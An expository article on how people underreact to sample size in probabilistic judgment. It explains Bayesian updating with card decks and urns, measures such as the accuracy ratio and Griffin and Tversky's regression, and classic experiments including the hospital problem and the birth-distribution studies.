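# Underreaction to sample size: how people discount the information in large samples

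## What a larger sample should do to a belief

Underreaction to sample size is people's tendency to change their beliefs, or their confidence in them, less than probability theory requires when the number of observations rises and everything else about the evidence stays the same. In the extreme case, called sample-size neglect, the number of observations does not affect the judgment at all. Both psychologists of judgment and behavioural economists study the tendency. The psychologist Ward Edwards and his students began the experimental work in the 1960s (Benjamin, 2018, *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*). Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky continued it in the 1970s, most famously with a question about how often boys clearly outnumber girls among the babies born in a large and a small hospital.

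A larger sample deserves more trust. The psychologists Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer cite Jacob Bernoulli, an early theorist of probability, as saying that even the "stupidest man" knows this. How much more trust it deserves is less obvious, and depends on whether the sample is used to decide between two hypotheses or to estimate a quantity.

### Deciding between two decks

Suppose someone has two very large decks of cards. In deck A, 2/3 of the cards carry the letter a and 1/3 carry the letter b. In deck B, 1/3 carry a and 2/3 carry b. The person tosses a fair coin to choose a deck, deals a few cards from it at random, and asks an observer which deck they came from.

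Before seeing any cards the observer should give deck A a probability of 50%. This is the prior. The probability after seeing the cards is the posterior, and Bayes' rule connects the two. The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability of deck A divided by the probability of deck B:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed cards are if they come from deck A than if they come from deck B. A single *a* has probability 2/3 under deck A and 1/3 under deck B, so its likelihood ratio is 2. Seeing an *a* therefore doubles the odds on deck A, and seeing a *b* halves them. The draws are independent, so the ratios for successive cards multiply.

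The general formula takes one more step. Write θ for the share of the majority letter, here 2/3. Psychologists call θ the diagnosticity of a draw, because it fixes how strongly one card points to one deck. If the sample holds Na cards with an a and Nb cards with a b, deck A produces that particular sequence with probability θ^Na × (1−θ)^Nb, and deck B produces it with probability (1−θ)^Na × θ^Nb. (An observer who learns only the totals has to count all the orders in which the cards could have come, but that number is the same for both decks and cancels.) With equal priors the prior odds are 1, and dividing the first probability by the second leaves

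posterior odds = (θ/(1−θ))^(Na−Nb)

For these decks θ/(1−θ) is 2, so the odds on deck A are simply 2 to the power Na−Nb. Here are three samples with the same proportion of a's:

| Cards seen | Difference | Odds on deck A | Probability of deck A | Log odds (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a's, 2 b's | 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 2 |
| 8 a's, 4 b's | 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 4 |
| 40 a's, 20 b's | 20 | about 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% | 20 |

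Most people's answers are much closer together than these. The percentage scale may be partly to blame, because it compresses differences near certainty. Going from 94% to 99.9999% adds only about six percentage points, but it raises the odds from 16:1 to 1,000,000:1. The last column avoids this problem by using log odds, the logarithm of the odds. Log odds turn multiplication into addition, so each a adds one unit and each b subtracts one. Ten times as many cards in the same proportion therefore change the log odds by exactly ten times as much.

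The only information the formula uses from the sample is the difference between the counts, not the proportion. That difference is 2 for two a's out of two cards and also for 51 a's out of 100 (51 minus 49). Both samples therefore give odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. Benjamin uses this pair to show how far the correct rule is from intuition. The two samples count equally as evidence because each b cancels an a, which leaves two a's in the sample of 100 after 49 pairs have cancelled.

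Part of the discomfort may arise because 51 a's out of 100 would be a strange result from either deck. Deck A would produce it about four times in 10,000 and deck B about once in 10,000, whereas the two a's have probabilities of 44% and 11%. The ratio is 4 to 1 in both cases, and only the ratio matters for choosing between the decks. An observer who saw 51 out of 100 might reasonably start to wonder whether the dealer was using a third deck, perhaps an even one. The exercise rules that out by assumption, but everyday problems seldom rule out such alternatives.

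*Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) gives a less extreme comparison, with an urn instead of the decks. Two thirds of the balls are one colour and one third are the other. One person draws 4 red balls and 1 white, and another draws 12 red and 8 white. The correct odds that the urn is mostly red are 8 to 1 for the first person and 16 to 1 for the second, although the first sample looks more impressive, at 80% red against 60%.

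What, then, does sample size contribute, if only the difference counts? The log odds can be split into three factors:

log odds = N × (Na−Nb)/N × log(θ/(1−θ))

N, the number of cards, cancels, but writing the factors separately is useful because people tend to see a sample as a proportion and a size. If the proportion is fixed, the log odds rise in proportion to N. In the definition of underreaction to sample size, "all else equal" means that the proportion and the decks stay the same while the number of cards grows. Dale Griffin and Tversky called the first factor the weight of the evidence and the middle factor its strength. The last factor depends only on the decks. A sample of 8 a's and 4 b's would justify only 84% if the decks were split 60 to 40, but 97% if they were split 70 to 30.

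### Estimating an average

Most evidence outside the laboratory comes as an average or a percentage, and people use it to estimate how large something is. Suppose a town wants to know its residents' mean commuting time, and individual times have a standard deviation (σ) of 15 minutes. The mean of a random sample of n residents will typically differ from the true mean by about the standard error, σ/√n. This is 1.5 minutes for 100 residents, and halving it to 0.75 minutes takes four times as many residents, or 400.

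The square root arises because independent deviations partly cancel. The variance of a sum of n independent observations is n times the variance of one, so the sum has a standard deviation of σ√n and the average has a standard deviation of σ√n/n, or σ/√n. Abraham de Moivre published the result in 1730. Wainer's *The Most Dangerous Equation* describes the harm that came from not knowing it, starting with the trial in which officials weighed a batch of new coins against a standard. In 1150 they set the permitted error at one part in 400 of the total weight. This allowance grew in proportion to the number of coins, but chance variation in the total grows only with the square root of that number. An allowance that suited a single coin would therefore be ten times too generous for a hundred.

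It may seem odd that log odds grow in proportion to n when the standard error shrinks only with √n. The two fit together. Ten times as many cards make the gap between the decks, 2/3 against 1/3, about 3.2 times as large when measured in standard errors, and log odds go roughly with the square of that distance. (Both results need independent observations. An error that all of them share, such as a clock that runs fast, does not shrink at all.)

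The standard error concerns the data alone, and the town will have had some idea of commuting times beforehand. Nosedal, in *Bayesian Inference for Normal Mean*, gives the rule for combining the two when both follow a normal distribution. Precision is one divided by the variance. The sample average has precision n/σ², the prior has precision 1/s² if its standard deviation is s, and the posterior precision is the sum. The best estimate is an average of the prior mean and the sample mean, each weighted by its share of the total precision. Multiply through by σ² and the weight on the data becomes

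n/(n+n0), where n0 = σ²/s²

The quantity n0 is the number of observations the prior is worth. Morita, Thall and Müller (2008), in *Determining the Effective Sample Size of a Parametric Prior*, show how to calculate it for a wide range of models. The simplest case is an unknown percentage whose prior is a beta distribution, the standard form, with parameters a and b. Here n0 is a+b, and n further observations raise the total to a+b+n. They point out that a prior worth 20 observations will dominate a data set of 10, since the data get a weight of only one third. They also suggest using n0 to check experts' beliefs. In one cancer trial, the investigators' stated beliefs about a single drug were worth 547 patients. Someone who had formed such beliefs from an earlier trial of about 100 patients would have reason to reconsider how confident they were.

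In the town example, suppose the prior mean is 30 minutes, the prior is worth 20 observations, and the sample average is 40 minutes.

| Residents sampled | Weight on the data | Best estimate (minutes) | Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation, minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 35.0 | 2.4 |
| 300 | 0.94 | 39.4 | 0.84 |
| 3,000 | 0.99 | 39.9 | 0.27 |

Increasing the sample from 300 to 3,000 residents moves the best estimate by only about half a minute, because at 300 the data already carry 94% of the weight. But the remaining uncertainty falls to a third of what it was. If the town would build a new bus lane only for a mean above 39 minutes, the smaller sample justifies about 67% confidence that the mean is high enough, and the larger one justifies more than 99.9%.

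An experiment that asks people for estimates needs a different standard from one that asks how sure they are. Under Bayes' rule, a participant may be right to give nearly the same estimate for 300 and 3,000 observations, but should be more sure with 3,000 unless something other than chance limits what the sample can show. Whether the estimate should change depends on the prior. If the town's prior had been worth 1,000 observations, the estimate should have risen from 32.3 minutes with 300 residents to 37.5 with 3,000. An experimenter who knows nothing about n0 therefore can't easily tell whether an unchanged estimate is an error. Comparing very small samples with moderate ones helps, because that is where the data begin to outweigh a weak prior and estimates should move most.

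### Three errors that look alike

Underreaction to sample size is often confused with two related ideas. One is the law of small numbers, the mistaken belief that even small samples closely resemble the population they come from. Tversky and Kahneman describe experienced research psychologists who held this belief. They put too much faith in results from small samples and badly overestimated the chance that such results would replicate. The other is underinference, which means drawing a weaker conclusion from evidence than Bayes' rule implies, whatever the sample size. (Its opposite is overinference.) Much of the older literature calls underinference "conservatism".

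One small sample is enough to show that someone trusts it too much, and underinference can appear with a sample of any size. Showing underreaction to sample size requires comparing how people respond to at least two samples of different sizes.

Three imaginary observers of the card decks illustrate the differences. The first judges by the proportion and treats every sample as if it had twelve cards. The second does the same, but as if every sample had three. The third takes all the information into account but reports half the correct log odds.

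| Cards seen | Correct | "Always twelve" | "Always three" | Half the log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a's, 2 b's | 80% | 94% | 67% | 67% |
| 8 a's, 4 b's | 94% | 94% | 67% | 80% |
| 40 a's, 20 b's | 99.9999% | 94% | 67% | 99.9% |

The "always twelve" observer is too sure after six cards, right after twelve and far too unsure after sixty. Anyone who tested this observer only on small samples would report excessive trust in small samples, and anyone who used only large ones would report conservatism, although the same flat response produces both results. The "always three" observer also ignores sample size but underinfers on every row, because its response is correct only at three cards, fewer than any row contains. Two responses can therefore be equally flat but cross the correct response at different sample sizes.

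The observer who halves the log odds also underreacts to sample size in a literal sense, because each extra card moves this observer half as far as it should. But this observer underreacts just as much to the proportion and to the make-up of the decks, and the reported log odds are half the correct ones at every sample size. If the observer were specifically insensitive to sample size, that fraction would fall as the sample grew.

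The idea that one flat response to sample size lies behind both findings comes from *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990), a technical report that includes a manuscript with Griffin. Tversky and Griffin asked 16 Stanford students about a coin that lands on one side three times out of five when spun, without telling them which side. Heads outnumber tails by 5 both when 5 of 5 spins are heads and when 19 of 33 are, so both results justify 88% confidence that the coin favours heads. The students' median answer was 92.5% for the 5 spins and 60% for the 33. On this account, Edwards found conservatism because his participants saw large samples of moderate strength, while the research psychologists were judging fairly strong effects in small samples.

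The two errors are very unequal, though. Estimates were less than five points too high for the small sample and 28 points too low for the large one. If people only neglected sample size, they would overinfer most from a single card, the smallest possible sample. Benjamin pools experiments of this kind and finds that, on average, people underinfer even from one card. Some of the underinference must therefore have another cause.

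## How underreaction to sample size is measured

Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *Subjective Probability*, tested people's response to sample size with decks like the two in the last section, changing only the number of cards drawn. They told three groups of people that the cards drawn from an unknown deck were 4 a's and 2 b's, 8 a's and 4 b's, or 40 a's and 20 b's, and asked each group for the probability that the cards came from deck A. Benjamin gives the median answers as 68% for 6 cards, 70% for 12 and 70% for 60. The correct answers are 80%, 94% and 99.9999%.

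These answers hardly change with sample size, so the underreaction is clear without any statistics. Most results are less extreme, and researchers need a measure to tell how much of the error comes from sample size.

### The accuracy ratio

The oldest measure is the accuracy ratio, which psychologists introduced in the 1960s. It is the log odds of a person's answer divided by the correct log odds. For 12 cards, an answer of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, or log odds of 1.22 in base 2. The correct log odds are 4, so the ratio is 0.31.

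| Cards seen | Median answer | Log odds of the answer | Correct log odds | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a's, 2 b's | 68% | 1.09 | 2 | 0.54 |
| 8 a's, 4 b's | 70% | 1.22 | 4 | 0.31 |
| 40 a's, 20 b's | 70% | 1.22 | 20 | 0.06 |

The fall in the ratio from row to row points to underreaction to sample size, since someone who just halved the log odds would score 0.5 in every row. A person who ignored sample size completely would give the same log odds for 60 cards as for 6, while the correct log odds would be ten times as large, so the ratio would fall by a factor of ten. In this study it fell by a factor of nine, which is almost complete neglect of sample size.

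The accuracy ratio also falls when the decks are easier to tell apart. Kahneman and Tversky repeated the three problems with decks split five sixths to one sixth, and the median answer was 70% for all three. Each surplus a now multiplies the odds by 5 instead of 2, so the ratios drop to 0.26, 0.13 and 0.03. Comparing 6 cards from the first pair of decks with 60 from the second would therefore mix the effect of sample size with the effect of how different the decks are.

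Benjamin suspects that the typical participant simply reported something close to the proportion of a's in the sample, which was 67% throughout. If so, the ratio still correctly describes the error, but it would be a mistake to read 0.06 as the weight these people gave to the evidence, because they may not have been weighing evidence at all.

### Separating the evidence from the prior

The accuracy ratio has a clear meaning only because both decks were equally likely at the start. Suppose instead that deck A starts with a probability of 80%, or log odds of 2, and that the sample has two more a's than b's, which adds another 2. The correct log odds are 4. Someone who answers 80% has an accuracy ratio of 0.5, but may have ignored the cards, ignored the starting probability, or given half weight to each.

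In 1980 the economist David Grether introduced a model that keeps these possibilities apart:

stated odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d

In logarithms it becomes a sum:

log of stated odds = c × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(prior odds)

A Bayesian has c = 1 and d = 1. Underinference means c is below 1, and overinference means c is above 1. When d is below 1, the person gives the prior too little weight, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. The three explanations of the 80% answer are c = 0 with d = 1, c = 1 with d = 0, and c = d = 0.5.

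With equal priors the prior odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the second term vanishes whatever d may be. What remains is c, and it equals the accuracy ratio. This is why so many urn experiments begin with a fair coin toss. (Evidence that is equally probable under both hypotheses would isolate d in the same way.)

People can give too little weight to both the evidence (c) and the prior (d), because the two weights don't have to add up to a fixed total. Benjamin concludes that people usually underweight both.

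Benjamin uses c and d to describe people's answers, without assuming that people have a fixed c in their heads. The value of c changes with the number of cards, their proportion and the make-up of the decks, so a single c estimated from a mixture of problems depends on which problems are included. It also can't show whether people underreact to sample size in particular. To measure that, researchers need either a separate c for each sample size or an equation in which sample size has its own coefficient.

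### A coefficient for sample size

Griffin and Tversky built such an equation in 1992. It starts from the last section's split of the correct log odds into sample size, sample proportion and the make-up of the decks. Taking logarithms a second time turns that product into a sum:

log(log odds) = log((Na−Nb)/N) + log N + log(log(θ/(1−θ)))

Each term on the right has a coefficient of 1. Griffin and Tversky estimated the coefficients from people's answers instead:

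log(stated log odds) = α0 + α1 × log((Na−Nb)/N) + α2 × log N + error

Here α1 measures the response to the strength of the evidence and α2 the response to its weight. Griffin and Tversky gave each student twelve problems, with 3 to 33 observations and proportions from 9 out of 17 to 5 out of 5. They kept θ at 3/5 in every problem, so the last term of the Bayesian formula is constant and becomes part of α0. If θ varies, that term needs a third coefficient.

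The constant, α0, captures underinference unrelated to sample size. For example, a person who always reports half the correct log odds has a lower α0, but α1 and α2 both equal 1. The coefficient α2 is below 1 only when a person's log odds grow too slowly as the sample grows.

To interpret α2, undo the outer logarithm. Stated log odds are then proportional to N raised to the power α2.

| Size coefficient | Ten times the data multiplies log odds by | Data needed to double the log odds |
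|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bayesian) | 10 | 2 times as much |
| 0.31 | 2.0 | 9 times as much |
| 0.17 | 1.5 | 59 times as much |
| 0 (sample-size neglect) | 1 | no amount is enough |

Griffin and Tversky reported a coefficient of 0.31, but Benjamin calculated 0.17 from their published medians. He and Griffin could not find the source of the difference. With a coefficient of 0.31, a person who gives odds of 4 to 1 after one sample would give about 16 to 1 after a sample ten times as large. If the person's log odds grew in proportion to sample size, the odds would be about a million to one. The answers about the card decks imply a coefficient of only 0.05 between 6 cards and 60.

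The double logarithm is undefined when the log odds are zero or negative, which excludes evenly split samples (Benjamin dropped 25 of these from his pooled analysis) and any person who answers 50% or favours the wrong deck. It also magnifies small differences near 50%. Moving an answer from 51% to 55% changes the left-hand side of the equation by 1.6, while moving it from 95% to 99% changes it by less than 0.5. Using median answers avoids most of these problems, but the medians may not reflect how any individual answers.

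Outside the laboratory, it may be impossible to fill in the right-hand side. The strength of a letter of recommendation is how warm it is, and its weight is how credible its writer is, but nobody can put a number on either. Tversky accepted that much everyday evidence doesn't divide neatly into strength and weight, but he still thought the distinction could explain when people are overconfident and when they are underconfident.

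### The number of observations people act on

Another approach, better suited to estimates than to choices between two decks, is to calculate how large a sample a Bayesian would have needed to reach the same belief as the participant. Kim, Walls and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization*, call this the perceived sample size.

The method uses the beta distribution from the last section, whose parameters a and b add up to the number of observations a belief is worth. Suppose someone's answers before seeing a survey fit parameters of 6 and 14, so their best guess is 30% and their belief is worth 20 observations. After the survey, their answers fit 30 and 40, which is worth 70 observations. Subtracting the old parameters from the new ones gives 24 people who said yes and 26 who said no. This person has updated as a Bayesian would after a survey of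 50 people, regardless of how many people it actually covered.

Kim and colleagues tried this on 800 online participants. Half saw a chart, based on 158 people, of how many women in the technology industry feel that mental health often affects their work. The other half saw the share of residents in assisted living centres who have dementia, based on 750,000 residents. The median perceived sample size was about 41 for the first group and 52 for the second. When the study was repeated with the sample sizes swapped between the topics, people were again far too uncertain about the large sample.

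The means were much higher, at 212 and 360. By the median, people treated 158 observations as about a quarter of that number, but by the mean they treated them as more than 158. The means are probably higher because perceived sample size depends on the inverse square of the spread a person states. Halving the stated spread quadruples the perceived sample size, so a few very confident people can raise the mean a lot. Both averages still show that people underreacted to the difference between the two samples, since neither gives a ratio close to 158 to 750,000.

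How people express their uncertainty matters too. In one of the four techniques, participants gave a best guess and then the probability that the truth lay within a quarter of that guess on either side. For a guess of 40% the range runs from 30% to 50%. Someone with almost no prior information should give that range a probability of about 99% after 158 observations and 100% after 750,000, so a difference of one percentage point has to carry nearly all the information about sample size. In two other techniques, participants gave five plausible values. If all five were identical the fitting method had no solution, and Kim and colleagues substituted a flat distribution, which represents almost no knowledge. Applied to a belief formed after 750,000 observations, that rule would turn a nearly correct answer into an extremely uncertain one. (They checked other ways of treating such cases in a supplementary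 analysis.)

In the fourth technique, participants spread 100 balls over bins five percentage points wide. These bins are too wide to show the certainty that 750,000 observations justify, but putting all the balls in one bin would show the certainty justified by more than 1,000. Participants could therefore have given answers that implied far more than 52 observations, but they mostly didn't.

The method also assumes that a person combined the prior and the data by Bayes' rule and misjudged only the sample size. This assumption clearly fails for some people. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 9 of the 50 participants ended up further from the data than they had started, which Bayes' rule could not produce for any sample size, given the proportion they saw. A low perceived sample size may also reflect doubts about how the surveyors chose their respondents, and such doubts can be sensible.

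### Answers close to certainty

A percentage scale leaves little room to express the high odds that large samples can justify. After 40 a's and 20 b's, a perfect Bayesian who has to answer in whole percentages below 100 can go no higher than 99%. That answer has log odds of 6.6, while the correct value is 20, so the accuracy ratio is 0.33. The same person would score almost exactly 1 for 12 cards. The scale alone can therefore make the ratio fall as the sample grows. It could account for a good part of the fall in experiments where people answer 95% or more, but it can't explain median answers of 70%, which are far below the scale's upper limit.

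Asking for odds instead of percentages removes the upper limit, and Benjamin notes that people do give more extreme answers in odds. Even then, their answers have sometimes fallen further short of the correct odds as the correct odds became more extreme, so people may be reluctant to express near-certainty on any scale.

A better safeguard is to compare samples of different sizes that have the same correct answer. Four of Griffin and Tversky's problems allow this: 3 heads out of 3 spins, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 9 and 10 out of 17. Heads outnumber tails by three each time, so the correct answer is 77% in all four. The median answers were less extreme for the larger samples. Neither the scale nor a dislike of extreme answers explains this, because people who worked out the right probability and then toned it down would tone down 77% by the same amount each time.

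In this comparison, however, the larger samples have proportions closer to one half. The comparison therefore shows that people give proportion too much weight relative to size, but not how they respond to size alone. It works best alongside comparisons like the one with card decks.

### Careless answers and people who do not update

Random errors can make people appear to underreact to sample size when their answers are averaged. If nine people out of ten are perfect Bayesians and the tenth always says 50%, the mean answer for 4 a's and 2 b's is 77% instead of 80%, and the accuracy ratio of that mean is 0.87. For 40 a's and 20 b's, the mean is 95% and the ratio falls to 0.21. The averages make it look as if everyone underreacts specifically to sample size, though no one in the group does. This happens because errors near certainty can go in only one direction, and a few of them remove most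 of the log odds. The median would be correct in both cases, which makes Kahneman and Tversky's result more credible because it concerns medians.

Real participants sometimes behave like the person who always says 50%. Benjamin cites several experiments in which a third to a half of participants did not change their answer after a new observation. *Belief adjustment* (Henckel, Menzies and colleagues, 2021) examined this in 245 students, who watched balls drawn one at a time from one of two urns and stated a probability after each. Every ball was informative, so a Bayesian would have changed their answer every time. Students repeated their previous answer on about 19 of 49 occasions in the basic version, and on about 27 when they also had a distracting side task. Rounding to whole percentages would have produced far fewer repeats.

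The estimate depends heavily on how researchers treat these repeats. When Henckel and colleagues counted each one as an update of size zero, the average response was 0.52 of what Bayes' rule requires. When they modelled the decision to change an answer separately from the size of the change, the typical response among those who did change was 0.82, and about a third of the students overreacted when they changed their answers. A c of about one half can therefore arise even when hardly anyone gives the evidence half weight.

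Inertia matters for measuring underreaction to sample size mainly if it varies with the amount of evidence. Henckel and colleagues found that students were more likely to change their answers when more evidence had built up since their last change. This should make the average response look more accurate in large samples, so this kind of inertia is unlikely to explain the fall in the accuracy ratio.

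### Observations that arrive one at a time

In many experiments, participants see the sample gradually and give a new answer after each draw. Researchers usually regress the log odds of each answer on the likelihood ratio of the latest draw, to estimate c, and on the log odds of the person's previous answer, to estimate d.

Using people's own earlier answers in this way creates two problems. The first is that people differ in how strongly they react. Someone who reacts strongly to every draw will already hold an extreme belief when the next draw arrives, and that draw will usually point the same way. If the regression assumes the same c for everybody, it can wrongly attribute part of this person's strong reaction to the earlier belief. The second problem is measurement error. If someone accidentally gives too high an answer, their next answer is unlikely to repeat the error, so the earlier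 belief seems to count for less than it does.

Möbius and colleagues, in work that Benjamin reviews, dealt with both problems by asking people to update their beliefs about their own scores on an IQ quiz. Participants took different versions of the quiz, and its difficulty shifted their earlier beliefs for reasons unrelated to how they handle new information. Using only the variation in beliefs that came from quiz difficulty gave results similar to those from the ordinary regression. An experiment by Barron had the same outcome. These results are reassuring, but Benjamin knew of no other studies that had made the correction.

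When people see cards one at a time, the accuracy ratio can also fall with sample size because they discount their earlier beliefs. Suppose a person gives each new card its full weight but shrinks the log odds of the earlier belief by a tenth whenever a card arrives (c = 1 and d = 0.9). Averaged over the possible orders of the cards, the final accuracy ratio is 0.78 after 6 cards and 0.17 after 60, even though the person judged only one card at a time and judged each one correctly. A falling ratio is therefore much better evidence of underreaction to sample size when people see the whole sample at once.

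### Paying people to be accurate

Unpaid participants might not bother to think about sample size. Benjamin's pooled estimate of c is 0.20 for all experiments that presented the sample at once, and 0.38 for those that paid for accuracy. The paid answers were also less noisy. But the coefficients for proportion and size in the double-log regression were similar with and without payment, and the weight on the prior was further from the correct value in the paid experiments (0.43, compared with 0.60 overall). The paid and unpaid experiments may have differed in other ways, including the problems used, so the gap between 0.20 and 0.38 doesn't isolate the effect of payment.

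Financial incentives for accuracy are weakest when a large sample makes the correct answer nearly certain. Henckel and colleagues used a quadratic rule that paid £18 minus £18 times the squared error. A person who says 94% when the correct probability is 99.9999% loses about six pence on average, although the odds are wrong by a factor of roughly 60,000. Saying 70% would lose them £1.62. A participant who cares only about the money therefore has a reason to avoid answering 70% but almost none to distinguish between 94% and near-certainty.

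The rule can itself create a bias. A cautious person can reduce the risk of a bad result by moving every answer towards 50%, which looks just like underinference. Henckel and colleagues therefore began with a task in which they told people the correct probabilities. Any departure from those probabilities had to come from attitudes to risk, so the researchers used these departures to correct people's later answers.

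### Telling one bias from another

A single probability is one number, and several different errors can produce it. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026), in *Belief Bias Identification*, proposes asking for a whole distribution instead, as Kim and colleagues did, but using it to separate biases. In the model, γ plays the part of c and δ the part of d. If a person's prior has parameters a and b and the sample contains k red balls and m blue ones, the posterior parameters are

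new a = γk + δ(a−1) + 1

new b = γm + δ(b−1) + 1

Suppose both prior parameters are 3 and the sample has 6 red balls and 2 blue. A Bayesian would estimate the share of red at 64%. Someone who gives the sample half its proper weight (γ = 0.5, δ = 1) ends with parameters 6 and 4, and estimates 60%. Someone who weighs the sample correctly but gives the prior two and a half times its proper weight (γ = 1, δ = 2.5) ends with 12 and 8, and also estimates 60%. A researcher who asked only for the estimate could not tell these two people apart, even though their beliefs differ in spread, since the first belief holds as much information as 10 observations and the second as much as 20.

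Gonzalez-Fernandez tested the model with urns whose share of red balls could take 99 different values. When the model allowed for only two errors, the participants as a group showed overinference and base-rate neglect. When it also allowed for other errors, such as reacting differently to good and bad news or reading too much into a run of one colour, the overinference disappeared but the base-rate neglect remained. The most common error among individuals was reading too much into runs.

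Estimates of c from simpler models may therefore contain errors unrelated to how much evidence a sample holds. Runs are especially relevant because larger samples tend to contain longer ones, so a person who responds to the run might seem to be responding to the sample's size. The model's γ is also the same for samples of every size, so to measure underreaction to sample size with it, an experimenter would have to let γ vary with the number of balls and see whether it falls as the number rises.

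## How much people expect samples to vary

Bayes' rule uses the probability of a sample under each hypothesis, so people with wrong ideas about what random samples look like will misjudge evidence even if they apply the rule perfectly. To study these ideas separately, psychologists ask people to predict samples rather than draw conclusions from them.

In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) asked researchers at two psychology meetings to imagine that they had run an experiment on 20 subjects and found a significant result that confirmed their theory, with z = 2.23 (2.23 standard errors from zero). The researchers then estimated how likely it was that 10 more subjects would give a significant result by themselves, on a one-tailed test. The median answer was 85%.

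A better answer is 48%. If the true effect is as large as it looked in the first group, the expected z for half as many subjects is the first group's z divided by √2, which is about 1.58. A one-tailed test requires 1.645, so the second group has slightly less than an even chance of reaching significance. Only 9 of the 84 respondents answered between 40% and 60%, and most greatly overestimated the chance that ten subjects would reproduce the first result.

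### The same distribution for 10, 100 and 1,000 births

People make the opposite mistake with large samples. In their 1972 paper, Kahneman and Tversky told one group of participants that a certain region has 1,000 births a day. They asked on what percentage of days the number of boys would be up to 50, 50 to 150, 150 to 250, and so on up to more than 950. A second group answered for 100 births a day and a third for 10, where each number of boys from 0 to 10 was its own category. Each group had to divide 100% among eleven categories. The answers describe a sampling distribution, which is the set of probabilities of the different results that random samples of a given size can give.

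The correct distribution narrows quickly as the number of births grows:

| Births per day | Middle category | Correct share of days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | exactly 5 boys | 25% |
| 100 | 45 to 55 boys | about 70% |
| 1,000 | 450 to 550 boys | 99.8% |

All three groups nevertheless gave the same distribution, as Benjamin reports in his review. Kahneman and Tversky got the same result when the underlying rate was 80% instead of 50%, and again when they asked about average heights. They did not test samples smaller than 10, and they expected people to do better when a sample is small enough to list every possible outcome. An earlier experiment by Peterson, DuCharme and Edwards supports this expectation, since its participants gave different distributions for samples of 3, 5 and 8 poker chips.

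### The two hospitals

Dividing 100% among eleven categories is hard, and Kahneman and Tversky also asked a much simpler question. A town has two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. About half of all babies are boys, but the percentage varies from day to day. For a year, each hospital recorded the days on which more than 60% of the babies were boys. Which hospital recorded more such days?

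The correct answer is the smaller hospital, which should have about 55 such days, compared with about 25 at the larger. In results Tversky and Kahneman published in 1974, only 22% of the students chose the smaller hospital. Another 22% chose the larger, and 56% said the two would be about the same.

Researchers have since repeated this result in several dozen studies with many variants of the question. *Intuitions About Sample Size* (Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, 1997) collected 29 results from three-option versions of the question. The share of participants who answered correctly ranged from 7% to 59%, with a median of 33%, which is what random guessing would produce. In one study, removing the "about the same" option raised the share of correct answers by more than 30 percentage points, although part of that gain is due to guesses being right more often with two options than with three.

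More schooling doesn't seem to help. *Preservice Mathematics Teachers' Understanding of Sampling* describes a study with a similar question, in which the share of pupils who made the error rose from 10% in grade 5 to 80% in grade 11. Among prospective teachers, the share was 89%. Older pupils may make the error more often because they have learned to compare proportions, and the question gives the same proportion, 60%, for both hospitals.

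### How the categories affect the answers

The birth study has a weakness that the hospital question mostly avoids. When people divide 100% among several categories, their answers depend on how the researcher has drawn the categories, an effect called partition dependence. In a study that Benjamin describes, Fox and Clemen asked business students how likely it was that Wharton would come first in a magazine's next ranking of business schools. One group gave probabilities for Wharton, four other named schools and "none of the above", and the median for Wharton was 30%. For another group, the researchers combined all the other schools, including the same four, into one category, and the median for Wharton was 60%.

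Both groups read the same names, so the second group had not simply forgotten Wharton's rivals. Fox and Clemen concluded that people start from an equal split across the categories and adjust too little. An equal split gives Wharton 17% with six categories and 50% with two.

With eleven categories, an equal split gives each one 9%. For 1,000 births, nearly all of the probability belongs in the middle category, so any pull towards 9% makes the distribution look too wide, even if participants understand how little the percentage varies. Kahneman and Tversky anticipated this problem and used eleven categories for every sample size. If the pull is equally strong each time, people with correct beliefs should still put more in the middle category for 1,000 births than for 10. Partition dependence, the pull towards an equal split, can therefore explain why the distribution for 1,000 births was too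 wide, but not why the distributions for all three sample sizes were the same.

An experiment by Olson in 1976 weakens this defence. Using the original categories, Olson got identical distributions for 100 and 1,000 births, as Kahneman and Tversky had. He then gave another group eleven much narrower categories for 100 births: fewer than 46 boys, each exact number from 46 to 54, and more than 54.

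| Category (100 births) | Median answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 boys (lowest, original categories) | 1% | about 0% |
| Fewer than 46 boys (lowest, narrow categories) | 3% | 18% |
| 45 to 55 boys (middle, original categories) | 40% | about 70% |
| Exactly 50 boys (middle, narrow categories) | 45% | 8% |

Exactly 50 boys can't be more likely than 45 to 55 boys, because that range includes 50. Olson's participants seem to have drawn a hump-shaped distribution across eleven spaces without thinking much about which numbers the spaces stood for. Kahneman and Tversky's participants may have done the same. If so, the identical distributions still show that people did not use sample size, but they are weak evidence of how much variation people expect among samples of 1,000.

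### Coin flips with the distortion removed

Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, designed two experiments to separate people's beliefs from the effect of the categories. The first had 104 customers at a Pittsburgh food court and the second had 308 Berkeley students. A computer had simulated a million sets of 10 flips of a fair coin, a million sets of 1,000 flips and, for the students, a million sets of a million flips. Participants estimated how often various results had occurred in them.

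Participants earned lottery tickets for accurate answers. The food court customers had, on average, about an 8% chance of winning $50, in addition to a small fixed payment. The students had at most a 5% chance of winning a separate prize on each question. These incentives were weak, as Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge, but the earlier studies of this kind had not paid for accuracy.

The categories strongly affected people's answers even to the simple question of how often 10 coin flips give exactly 5 heads. The correct answer is 25%.

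| Number of categories | Customers' mean answer | Students' mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (5 heads, or anything else) | 39% | 34% |
| 3 | 36% | 33% |
| 5 | 28% | 32% |
| 11 | 20% | 28% |

Participants also judged each of the eleven possible results on a separate screen, and their answers did not have to add up to 100%. The customers' mean answers added up to 345% and the students' to 165%.

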